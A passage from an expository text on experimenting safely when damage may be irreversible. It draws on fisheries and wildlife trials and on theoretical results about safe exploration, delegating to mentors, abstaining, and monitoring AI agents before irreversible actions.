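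The total number of units also matters. If a manager has N units and tries something that could permanently damage n of them, the average gain is 1.9N − 4.9n. Risking one unit is therefore worthwhile for a manager with three units, but not with two. With only one unit, the trial loses 3.0 on average, which is why experiments that could destroy a river's only salmon run are so hard to justify.

One year of data is rarely conclusive. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a one-year trial on one unit gains only 2.1 on average, and a trial on three units loses 0.2. When damage is permanent, watching the same unit for longer is a less harmful way to get more data than testing more units, because watching a unit that is already damaged does no further harm. If the manager waits five years before deciding about the other nine units, the average gain from a single trial unit rises to 8.1.

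### Few units at full strength

Walters and Holling found that minor experiments on a single system lower performance without teaching much. A minor experiment there means a weak version of the action, such as a small increase in the number of spawners on the Fraser River. Because the finding is limited to single systems, it conflicts less with this advice than it seems to.

A designer who wants to limit the damage should usually reduce the number of units and keep the treatment at full strength. If the manager uses the new policy on one unit out of ten, the two hypotheses still predict yields of 0.5 and 1.2 for that unit, a difference of 0.7. A half-strength version that halved both the possible gain and the possible loss would reduce the difference to 0.35, and the manager would need four times as many observations to tell the hypotheses apart.

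Testing on a few units doesn't work for effects that appear only when many units change at once. A procedure that runs well on one database may overload a shared server when it runs on all of them. The company then has to expand in stages and treat each stage as a new experiment, much as it did when it first converted a tenth of its records.

### Closing part of a fishing ground

Managers tried dividing a large system into units on Australia's North West Shelf, where foreign trawlers had fished since 1959. In the early 1960s, emperors and snappers, both valuable fish, made up 40% to 60% of the weight of research catches. By 1983 they made up about 10%, while less valuable threadfin bream and lizardfish had become more common.

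*Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury, 1991) compares four possible explanations for the decline of the valuable species. The first is that they reproduce too slowly to withstand the fishing. The second and third add competition between species. The fourth is that trawl nets had removed the sponges and corals among which the valuable fish lived. If the fourth was right, a trap fishery, which leaves the seabed alone, could be worth A$137 million to A$149 million. Under the other three, the best trap fishery would be worth A$54 million to A$85 million, with a much lower rate of fishing.

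Sainsbury simulated several plans, including the possibility that a trap fishery would fail to develop.

| Plan | Expected value (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| Keep trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Switch to traps at once, without a trial | 35.4 |
| Keep trawling and surveying for five years, then choose | 35.6 |
| Five-year trial on the whole shelf, then choose | 37.4 |
| Five-year trial on half the shelf, then choose | 40.6 |

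In the trials, all fishing stopped for two years and trapping followed for three. In the half-shelf plan, trawling continued on the other half.

Knowing the right model at the start would have made the no-trial plan worth A$10.4 million more. The half-shelf trial gained half of that amount, and the whole-shelf trial gained about a fifth. The half-shelf trial also distinguished the models better, probably because managers could compare a trawled half with an untrawled one. Knowing the right model for certain when the trial ended would have added another A$1.0 million after the half-shelf trial and A$3.1 million after the whole-shelf trial. The calculation assumed that the two halves were identical and isolated from each other.

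Federal managers were at first content to leave things as they were, but they and the state's managers closed one part of the shelf to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another in 1987, and left a third open. In 1988 Australian trawlers moved into the closed areas, which nobody had anticipated in the simulations, and managers had to restrict them too. *Design of operational management strategies for achieving fishery ecosystem objectives* (Sainsbury, Punt and Smith, 2000) reports that the experiment had still distinguished the competing hypotheses by 1991 and earned more than expected. Seabed life and the fish associated with it had both increased, as the fourth explanation predicted.

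The long-term results are more mixed. *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2017 survey of 100 sites. Seabed life in the region had largely recovered to within a few percent of its estimated level before trawling, and fish had increased in most areas, including one where trawling was still relatively heavy. But fish had not increased significantly in one area closed to trawling since 1998, and they had declined, for unexplained reasons, in another area that was mostly in a marine park closed to trawling since 1993.

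Keesing and colleagues suspect that the area closed in 1998 never had much seabed life, and that managers may have closed it because the fishery had little use for it. This is a problem for any small trial, because the units that are easiest to risk may also be the least like the others, and the results may then not apply where they matter most.

The shelf was in some ways an easy place to experiment. The existing fishery earned Australia little, the foreign fleet could fish elsewhere, and the fish were short-lived enough to respond quickly. The trial also removed a source of damage, so the main risk was losing a few years of income.

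### When leaving units alone does the damage

Treating fewer units protects the untreated ones only if they are safe under the present policy. Barred owls have spread from eastern North America into Pacific coast forests, where they displace the threatened northern spotted owl. In *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator* (2021), David Wiens and colleagues describe an experiment in five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California. They removed barred owls from one part of each area, killing about 2,500 in total, and left them alone in another part. Spotted owls fared worst where barred owls were left alone.

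In areas where researchers removed barred owls, spotted owl numbers then fell by an average of 0.2% a year, compared with 12.1% a year in the control areas. At those rates, spotted owl numbers would fall over five years by 1% in the treated areas and by almost half in the control areas.

The control areas were necessary because spotted owl numbers also depend on weather and the state of the forest. Without these areas, researchers could not have told how much of the difference was due to removing barred owls. But the experiment's harm included the spotted owls lost in the control areas as well as the barred owls that the researchers shot, and a local population that shrinks far enough may not recover. A designer should therefore estimate the losses in both the control and treated groups, and choose the number of controls as carefully as the number of treated units.

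The experiment was still much smaller than the plan it informed. In 2024, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service approved killing up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. The researchers had killed about 0.6% of that number to find out whether removal worked.

### Units that affect one another

Dividing a system into units limits damage only if the damage doesn't spread between them. *Design of a Large Scale Experiment for Measuring Effects of Fishing* (Walters and Sainsbury, 1990) describes a plan for an experiment on the Great Barrier Reef with at least eight clusters of five reefs each. In every cluster, one reef would stay closed to fishing, two would close at the start, and boats would fish the other two heavily for the first five years.

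The plan could fail if many fish moved between reefs, because boats might then deplete a whole cluster by fishing only a few of its reefs. The experiment would do more damage than intended, and comparing fished reefs with closed ones would not reveal the extra damage, because the closed reefs would decline too. Walters and Sainsbury therefore proposed a two-year pilot study in which researchers would tag fish to see how far they travelled. If the fish travelled far, each experimental unit would have to be larger than a single reef.

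A designer of software agents can run a similar check. Two customers' databases look like separate units, but if they share a backup system, one experiment can destroy the backups of both. The two databases are therefore a single unit for any action that might damage the backups.

### Exploring only where the agent can get back

A robot or software agent may have only one environment, with nothing to divide into units. It can still limit the damage by restricting where it goes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, imagine that someone may recall the agent at a random moment. A plan is acceptable if

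probability of getting home after the recall ≥ δ

where δ is a safety level that the designer chooses, and the probability takes account of the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

Before making a change, the agent must have a single plan for undoing it that is likely enough to work, given everything the agent doesn't know. Knowing that some plan would work is not enough. Suppose an agent is considering a change to a database, and it knows that one of two restore commands will recover the database and the other will overwrite the backup, but not which. One of the commands will work, but the agent has only a 50% chance of picking it. If the agent requires a 90% chance of recovery, it should not make the change.

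Deciding whether any acceptable plan exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a program can check efficiently. The agent then rejects some plans that are safe enough, but never accepts one that fails the original condition.

A test of the method simulated a Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend steep slopes that it couldn't climb. The measure of learning was how much the uncertainty (entropy) of its map fell in 15,000 steps.

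| Required chance of return | Fall in the map's entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to be certain of returning could not explore at all. Another rover had to have a 98% chance of returning but calculated that chance from the average of the possible maps, and it did as badly as the unrestricted rover.

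The simulation measured only learning, so the table makes 70% look better than it would be for a real rover, which is worth far more than a map. The guarantee also applies to each step rather than to the whole journey. If each of 100 steps carried an independent 2% risk of leaving the agent unable to return, the agent would have only a 13% chance of avoiding that outcome.

### Growing a set of safe actions

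Another method starts from a small set of states known to be safe and expands it using measurements. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value, which must stay at or above a threshold h. The agent also knows a limit L on how fast this value can change with distance. If l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the value at a safe state s′, the agent can classify s as safe when

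l(s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h

Suppose a server must keep at least 20 gigabytes of memory free, and each extra job uses at most 2. With 50 jobs running, the agent is confident that at least 30 gigabytes are free, so it can safely go up to 55 jobs. With 55 running, it finds at least 26 gigabytes free, so it can go up to 58.

Before entering a new state, the agent also checks that it can get there and back through safe states. It measures the state it is most uncertain about among the safe states that might help it identify more safe ones. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds nearly every state it can reach safely.

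The researchers tested the method on a 120-by-70-metre patch of Martian terrain with a hill and a crater. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't check whether it could return got stuck quickly. Another checked whether it could return but not whether the slopes were safe, and it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. However, the researchers used a less cautious setting than their proof requires and tuned the model to the terrain, so the proof doesn't cover the rover's success.

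The method can fail if the limit L is wrong. If the server fails suddenly at 57 jobs for a reason unrelated to memory, the agent will cross that point while still calculating that it is safe. The same would happen in a lake with a hidden threshold. The method also never reaches a safe area that lies beyond unsafe ground, however valuable that area may be.

Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" starts with the actions that are safe under every hypothesis and adds more as observations rule hypotheses out. It doesn't assume gradual change. Each hypothesis's list of safe actions must include a best action for every state, and the agent chooses at random among the actions that appear on every remaining list. Suppose an agent has to delete the older of two tables but doesn't know which is older. Reading the dates is safe under both hypotheses, and once the agent has read them, deleting the older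 table is safe too.

Sometimes the agent will get stuck because its hypotheses have too few safe actions in common. It could then ignore some of the hypotheses, at the risk that one of those is true. If their combined probability is 3%, the agent accepts up to a 3% chance of relying on the wrong lists of safe actions. Ideally it would keep the most probable set of hypotheses that lets it proceed.

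Kosoy speculated that finding this set may be related to the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. If so, an agent might be able to efficiently find a nearly best set, but not the best one.

### What a simulator can replace

An agent can make mistakes in a simulator or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) without harming the real system. For ordinary software, the test copy can be nearly exact. If a command would delete the wrong rows in a company's database, it will usually do the same in a copy with the same software version, settings and data, so the company can find the fault without risking customers' data.

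Simulation is also good for finding plans that can't work. Sainsbury and colleagues describe how the International Whaling Commission simulated its whole procedure for setting catch limits, from estimating whale numbers to making decisions. The simulation showed that an important reason the procedure failed was that some of its estimates were inadequate. Nobody could have seen this by studying the estimates alone, because the problem depended on how the commission used them. Sainsbury and colleagues argue that if a strategy fails in a simple model, there is little reason to expect it to succeed in a more complicated world.

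Passing the test means less, because a strategy that works in every simulated world may fail in one that nobody simulated. The North West Shelf simulations included four explanations for the change in the fish. They could show which trial was likely to distinguish the explanations, but only closing real fishing grounds could show which explanation was right. A sandbox has the same limits wherever it differs from the real system. It may have no colleagues who edit the same file, no customers who act on a mistaken email, and too little traffic to overload anything. A test environment with a working password for the real mail server is not a sandbox, because an experiment there could send real email.

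Simulation can also help set a limit on real damage. Under a United States law that protects marine mammals, the number that fishing may kill by accident each year is

limit = 0.5 × N × R × F

where N is a deliberately low estimate of the population, R is the fastest rate at which the population can grow and F is a safety factor between 0.1 and 1. For whales and dolphins, the default for R is 0.04, and the default for F is 0.5. If N is 10,000, the limit is 100 animals a year. The method's developer chose the defaults by simulating populations with biased or imprecise data, and checking that healthy ones stayed healthy for 20 years and depleted ones recovered within 100.

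The limit gets stricter when people know less, because a poor survey lowers N. A damage limit for a software agent could work the same way. If the company isn't sure how many records it could restore, it should base the limit on a low estimate.

### Many copies are not many units

A thousand copies of an agent do not give a company a thousand chances to experiment, because the experimental units are the systems on which the copies act. The copies are also very similar, so if one misinterprets a warning message, the others are likely to do the same.

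Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between results. For the purpose of estimating an average, n correlated results are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten results are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under 2. Comparing treated databases with untreated ones removes the effects of a busy week or a network failure that hit both groups. It doesn't remove a flaw in the way the model carries out the new procedure, because only the treated databases are exposed to it.

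The company learns more from a trial that covers different software versions, kinds of data and, if possible, models, because a thousand successes on nearly identical databases are weak evidence about an unusual one.

Copies also need a shared limit on how much they risk. Suppose ten copies each manage one of the ten units in the permanent-damage example. Each correctly calculates that a trial on one unit is worth 14.1 to the group, and each independently tries the new policy. The company has then treated all ten units, for an expected loss of 30. Before starting an experiment, a copy should have to reserve part of a shared damage budget, and wait if the others have already used it up.

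## Ask for help or abstain when the situation is unfamiliar

A damage budget limits what an agent can lose by guessing, but in an unfamiliar situation the agent may not have to guess. It can ask a mentor, or it can abstain by taking a default action known to be safe. An agent cannot tell two unlabelled buttons apart by reasoning alone, so the guarantees below all rely on asking or abstaining. These guarantees differ in what the mentor has to know and in how often the agent has to ask.

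### Delegating until the hypotheses agree

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which is to let the mentor act. It then sees what the mentor did and what happened. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the mentor behaves in it, and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and works out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
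2. It follows this policy for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the agent acts. Otherwise it delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff η.

The check works as a safety test because Kosoy requires that the mentor never enter a trap and that, in every state, the mentor take a best long-term action with probability above some ε. So if a hypothesis implies that the mentor might take an action, that action is safe under that hypothesis.

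Suppose a company's system leaves behind the same kind of folder every night, and the agent can delete or compress it. Under the "junk" hypothesis, deleting is best, and the administrator deletes the folders 20% of the time and compresses them otherwise. Under the "archive" hypothesis, the folders hold the only copy of customers' records, and the administrator always compresses them. The agent initially gives each hypothesis a 50% probability. When it samples "junk", the best action is to delete the folder, but under "archive" the administrator would never delete it, so the agent delegates to the administrator.

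If the administrator deletes a folder, "archive" is wrong, and the agent can then delete such folders itself. If "archive" is true, the administrator compresses the folder every time, and each delegation multiplies the odds on "junk" by 0.8. With η at 1%, the agent drops "junk" after 21 delegations without having deleted anything. If the administrator would delete junk only 1% of the time, the agent would need 458 delegations to drop "junk".

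The mentor can therefore be mediocre. Under "junk", the administrator takes the best action one night in five, and the agent learns to take it every night. An agent that always delegated would do no better than its mentor, who can satisfy Kosoy's conditions even by picking at random among harmless actions.

### What the bound is worth

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count significantly in the agent's objective. Kosoy proves that regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations at most as the 1/4 power. For an effective horizon of 100 million steps, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about one million for regret and 100 for delegations.

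The agent delegates so rarely because it learns something each time. A delegation happens only when the surviving hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's choice helps to separate them. If there are N hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is at most of order

ln N / (ηε)

With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300, which is still a tiny share of 100 million steps.

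The constants do more harm to the regret bound. Let A be the number of actions and t the steepest rate at which the best achievable value changes with γ, which was 100 in the earlier example of a blunder that stops all earnings for 100 steps. The figure of one million has to be multiplied by

[N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4)

and by a further constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. With N = 10, ε = 0.1, A = 10 and t = 100, the factor is about 261. The bound then allows a regret of 261 million when the most the agent could earn is 100 million, so it promises nothing. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, the effective horizon would have to be about 47 trillion steps before the bound guaranteed 90% of the best reward. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes the factor nearly three times as large. The agent may do much better than this worst case, but a designer can't quote "100 delegations"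 as a forecast.

The agent drops unlikely hypotheses so that it doesn't keep delegating forever over remote possibilities, but it might drop the true one. The chance of that is at most η(N − 1), or 9% with ten hypotheses and η at 1%. A designer who finds 9% too high can lower η, but the agent will then delegate more often.

### Surviving every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the finite list of hypotheses. They also replace the usual objective, a sum of rewards, with a product. Let m_t be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided it so far. The aim is to maximise

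m_1 × m_2 × … × m_T

which is the chance of getting through all T steps. Small risks add up over many steps, so the total shortfall from the mentor's survival chance has to go to zero as T grows. Sublinear regret would not be enough. The agent never observes the probabilities, and all its information comes from seeing what the mentor does.

In general this is impossible, because any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof represents the possible situations as points between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent can't learn which action is safe in one section by seeing what the mentor does in another.

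Suppose there are 20,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries. The agent learns the right action in at most 5% of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess has only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, because the proof limits how quickly the risk can change between neighbouring situations. But the agent guesses wrong about 475,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.3%.

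The good case requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. "Delete any log older than some number of days" is such a class, because a few answers narrow down the number of days. This construction does not meet the requirement, because its policy follows an unrelated rule in each of 20,000 sections. Formally, the class must have finite complexity, and for some classes there must also be a restriction on how the situations arise.

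The good case also requires "local generalisation", which means that if the mentor took an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Local generalisation isn't enough on its own, because it also holds in the impossible case.

The agent then combines two rules. The first is to keep a weighted set of candidate policies, reduce the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and normally follow one of them. The second is to ask for help unless the mentor has taken the proposed action in an earlier situation close enough to the present one. The first rule makes mistakes rare and the second keeps each one small. Together they drive both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help toward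 zero.

Matching the mentor's chance of survival is of little value if the mentor will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

### From survival to high reward

An agent can survive without being useful. In their 2025 paper, the one with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking less and less often. Their proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three reductions. With one-dimensional situations and 100 million steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they work like this:

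1. Start with an algorithm that sees the mentor's answer at every step, and let it see the answer on only a million steps chosen at random. It now gets 1% of the feedback, so it may make about 100 mistakes for every one that it made before. The original algorithm makes very few, so the total is about 100.
2. Make the agent ask whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 1/10,000 away. Each of the 100 mistakes can then add only about 1/10,000 to the total risk, which comes to 1%.
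3. Leave the algorithm as it is. The agent never observes rewards, so its behaviour has to be safe whichever outcomes turn out to be catastrophic. It therefore can't end up in any group of states much more often than the mentor does. If the total extra risk is 1%, the agent loses at most about 1% of the reward, or one million.

In general, both the regret and the number of queries grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent rises from 0.75 in one dimension to about 0.95 in ten because the agent needs a mentor's answer near every situation it may meet. To have an answer within about a tenth of the full range in each dimension, it needs around 10 answers in one dimension and 10 billion in ten.

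Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, give the agent a different kind of help. The agent specifies a policy and asks for a rollout, a record of what happens when someone follows that policy from the current state. The helper has to find out what would happen but doesn't have to know what the agent should do. Regret grows as the square root of the number of time steps, T, in a large class of problems, and the number of steps in the rollouts grows as the logarithm of T.

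| Method, over 100 million steps | Regret | Amount of help | What these figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | 1 million | 100 delegations | Steep growth with the number of hypotheses |
| Plaut and colleagues, one dimension | 1 million | 1 million queries | The rate L and the complexity of the mentor's policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, ten dimensions | 43 million | 43 million queries | The same |
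| Maillard and colleagues | 10,000 | 18 rollout steps | How bad an irreversible action can be |

Plaut and colleagues point out that the omitted quantity can make both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T in the worst case, so the last row's large advantage over the others is not guaranteed. Rollouts also require a setting where someone can try the agent's plan safely. An administrator can run the plan on a faithful copy of a database and report the result, but testing a plan on a river means carrying out the experiment that the agent was trying to avoid.

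The standards also differ between rows. Kosoy's agent approaches the performance of the best possible policy, whereas the agent in the 2025 paper approaches that of its mentor. To reach the higher standard, Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, because an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same one twice.

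### How much the mentor must know

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor if its predicted value falls to −1 or below. The mentor only needs to know a safe action, which is easier than recognising every catastrophe in advance, as a mentor who blocks dangerous proposals must. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a very large loss, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from novelty and a lot to lose. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also hands over control when its worst case looks bad enough.

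The agent can have several mentors, and its performance approaches that of the best one. To learn from them, it hands over control at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. But the safety theorem shows only that the agent will not be the first to do certain things. A careless mentor can do them while in control, and the agent may then do the same. Adding a mentor can therefore improve performance but reduce safety, so a company should add only people it would trust to run the system alone.

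### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains or commits to following a policy it already has. Abstaining always scores 0, while committing can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from them. The agent learns only from committing.

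Their first theorem shows why caution is necessary. Suppose that L is 1 and that the chance of an input lying more than r units from the familiar ones is 1/r, for any r above 1. Then the chance of losing about 1,000 or more is 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing about a million or more is 1 in a million, and so on without limit. The expected loss is infinite, so an agent that commits on its first input without checking how unfamiliar that input is has infinite expected regret. In practice, losses are limited. If the company can't lose more than a million, the expected loss is about 14, which is still much larger than the possible gain of 1.

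The second theorem shows that, as with the two buttons, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret when inputs are too far from anything familiar. Suppose that every input in a run of T steps lies T units from anything familiar, and that committing always earns 1 in one world but always loses T − 1 in another. The inputs look the same in both worlds, so the agent has to decide whether to commit without knowing which one it is in. With 1,000 steps, its regret is 1,000 in the first world if it never commits, and at least 999 in the second if it commits even once.

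Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn something. It draws a trusted region around the familiar inputs with a radius of ln T, and abstains from everything outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until

average reward in the cell + margin of error + largest variation within the cell < 0

Inside the region, the agent keeps trying inputs in a cell until the evidence shows that they are harmful, and then it abstains in that cell for good. Only the choice of radius makes the agent cautious. For a million steps the radius is 13.8, so with L = 1 a single mistake inside the region loses at most about 14, which the agent can recover. In one dimension, the region has roughly 2,800 cells.

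The regret has two parts. Learning inside the region contributes a term of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1)

and abstaining outside it loses up to 1 for every input that falls there. With the 1/r distribution, about 7% of inputs do in a run of a million steps, and the share shrinks very slowly as T grows. For inputs that rarely stray far, this part is negligible.

Always abstaining has a regret of at most T, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. If we set the constants to 1 and ignore inputs outside the region, this takes about 25 million steps in one dimension and roughly 10³⁹⁰ in ten. Liaw and Plaut say that the result is most meaningful in low dimensions. The algorithm also needs to know L and how noisy the rewards are, and it assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. It doesn't cover real traps, because any finite loss in this model becomes negligible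 when T is large enough.

### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

The 2025 paper's method depends on measuring perfectly how far the present situation is from earlier ones, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for complex inputs. The measure also has to reflect danger. Two database tables may have nearly the same name, size and layout, while one is a scratch copy and the other is the company's only ledger. An agent that compares names and sizes will treat the ledger as familiar and won't ask for help. A lake just below its threshold also looks similar to one just above it. L would have to be very large to allow for the difference, and the guaranteed bound on regret grows in proportion to L.

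Current software agents can also miss gaps in what they have been told. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask about these facts, and a language model playing the human answered only questions that addressed one of them. Four leading models from early 2026 each attempted every task three times.

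On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% when given all the facts and 39% when it had to ask for them. It asked for 61% of the missing facts, more than any other model. On the programming tasks, no model asked for more than 37%, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 67% to about 1% when it had to ask. The missing facts were ordinary requirements, such as how long a "quick" pit stop lasts, so the test doesn't measure how agents behave before an irreversible action. But a model that confidently guesses a missing requirement could also guess which table to delete.

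Requiring the agent to ask all its questions at the start would not solve this, because it has to look around before it can know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, the share of missing facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The agent therefore needs safe, read-only ways to explore. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

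An agent can decide whether to ask by comparing the expected loss from guessing with the loss from asking. If a mistake means a loss of 1,000 and asking means a loss of 2, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a related rule, in which a small model passes a task to a stronger one. It finds that the rule's success depends on how closely the small model's confidence matches its real success rate, and leaves open whether the match is close enough in current language models. For irreversible actions, the cutoff is a very small probability, and such probabilities are the hardest to check. A company would need about 1,500 cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.2%. It will rarely have that many for an unusual deletion, so requiring the agent to always ask is safer than relying on the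 agent's own estimate.

### Mentors who are wrong, tired or late

In Kosoy's setup, the mentor may be mediocre but must never make a fatal mistake. Suppose a real mentor makes a fatal mistake in one of every 10,000 answers. The chance of disaster is about 1% over 100 questions, but disaster is practically certain over a million. Asking more often is safer only if the mentor is less likely than the agent to make a fatal mistake on the same question.

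A mentor's mistake can also mislead the agent. In the folder example, the administrator never deletes a folder under the "archive" hypothesis. If the administrator deletes an archive folder by accident, the agent rules out the true hypothesis at once and starts deleting customers' records itself. The designer can prevent this by including a chance of accidental deletion in the "archive" hypothesis. If that chance is 1%, one deletion multiplies the odds of "junk" by only 20. But then an action may be unsafe even if the mentor might take it, so the designer has to decide how often a mentor must take an action before the agent may copy it.

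In simulation, a learner can do better when it is free to depart from an expert's advice. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert planned routes across a frozen lake without allowing for slippery ice, and never reached the other side. A learner that could depart from the expert's route reached it in 98.5% of episodes, while one that first imitated the expert and then practised never did. The successful learner could find out where the expert was wrong by falling through the ice, because a fall only ended the episode. An agent can't correct an expert this way when its mistakes are irreversible.

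Bad help can also be worse than none. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports that a learner may gain nothing from a mistaken expert's data, and that data from an expert acting as though in a different world can increase the learner's regret. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller takes over when a simulated robot is about to fall. With a poor enough controller, one walking robot had about three times as many falls as it did when learning alone.

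The proofs also don't count the mentor's time, and they assume that answers are immediate. If each answer takes five minutes, 100 of them fill about one working day, while a million would take one person around 40 years. A mentor who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them carefully, so the error rate can rise with the number of questions. A company can measure this by occasionally including a request that the mentor should refuse.

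The situation may have changed by the time the agent acts on a mentor's answer. For example, an administrator might approve deleting a table at noon, and someone might start using it before the agent deletes it at five. Before acting, the agent should compare the current state with the one the mentor saw, and ask again if the difference matters.

### When inaction is not safe

Liaw and Plaut give abstaining a score of 0 in every situation. That works when an agent can safely do nothing, such as leaving an old file alone, but stopping in the fast lane because of an unrecognised object is one of the most dangerous things a car can do. The biologists who left the last Christmas Island pipistrelles in the wild had no safe default either.

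A designer can compare abstaining with acting by multiplying the chances of survival at each step. Suppose an old database has a 0.1% chance each day of failing and destroying its contents. Moving the contents to a new system has a one-time 5% risk of losing them, but they are safe if the move succeeds. An agent that abstains every day because 5% is fifty times 0.1% has a 69% chance of still having the data after a year, compared with 95% if it moves them now. The designer should test the default of abstaining over the whole period the agent may have to rely on it.

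Different situations may also need different default actions. A robot arm holding a glass can safely stop moving, but it can't safely let go. Someone has to write the list of defaults before the agent meets the situations it covers, so the list is a form of prior knowledge.

### When nobody knows where the traps are

In ecology there is often no mentor in Kosoy's sense. The biologists on the Fraser River could be fairly confident that keeping to familiar spawning numbers would not ruin the run, but none of them had seen what happened beyond that range. An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations may be asking about situations the experts haven't seen either.

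Experts can still supply hypotheses, rough estimates of how likely each one is, and predictions of what each action would do. The crane specialists at Necedah provided all of these, although their list missed chick deaths. An agent can use what such a panel provides as a prior, but the panel can't certify that an action is safe, so the agent should not treat the panel's favourite action as one that a mentor has taken.

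How a manager combines the answers also matters when an action might lead into a trap. Suppose nine experts say a new fishing rule has no chance of destroying a fish stock, and the tenth says it certainly will. The average is 10%, which doesn't show why they disagree. Under Kosoy's check, the manager would keep the tenth expert's model as a separate hypothesis and hold the rule back until evidence ruled that model out. The manager can then ask what the tenth expert has seen that the others haven't, and look for a harmless observation that would settle the matter. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts who trained on the same data may all overlook the same danger.

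Experience with other systems can partly fill the gap. Someone who has watched a similar lake collapse knows what preceded the collapse, and that knowledge applies to the extent that the two lakes are alike. This is local generalisation between systems instead of between states, and it fails in the same way if the lakes differ in something nobody measured.

Software agents are usually better off, because people built the systems they work on and someone may know exactly what a command does. But the engineer who set up an old database may have left, and the person on call may know no more about it than the agent. Before naming someone as a mentor for an irreversible action, a company should check whether that person has carried it out on a comparable system and knows what happened afterward. If nobody has, the company should treat any advice as a hypothesis and look for a copy of the system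 to test it on.

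## Monitor, stop and revise

Someone has to notice if a trial goes badly and end it, whether a company is testing an agent's plan on a copy of a database or on the real one. Before the trial starts, the people running it should write down what they will measure, how large a change they can detect and how soon, which result will stop the trial, and who may stop it. If they leave these choices until the results arrive, anyone who wants to continue can explain away a bad result.

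### What monitoring can detect

Suppose managers change the flow of a river and count its young fish every autumn. Long records show an average count of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200. The managers set a date for a single test. They will stop if the average count since the change is so low that a harmless flow would produce it only 5% of the time. If the new flow really lowers the average by d, they have an 80% chance of detecting this after about

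n = 6.2 × (σ / d)²

yearly counts, where σ is the standard deviation.

| Years of counts | Smallest drop with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 9 | 17% |
| 25 | 10% |

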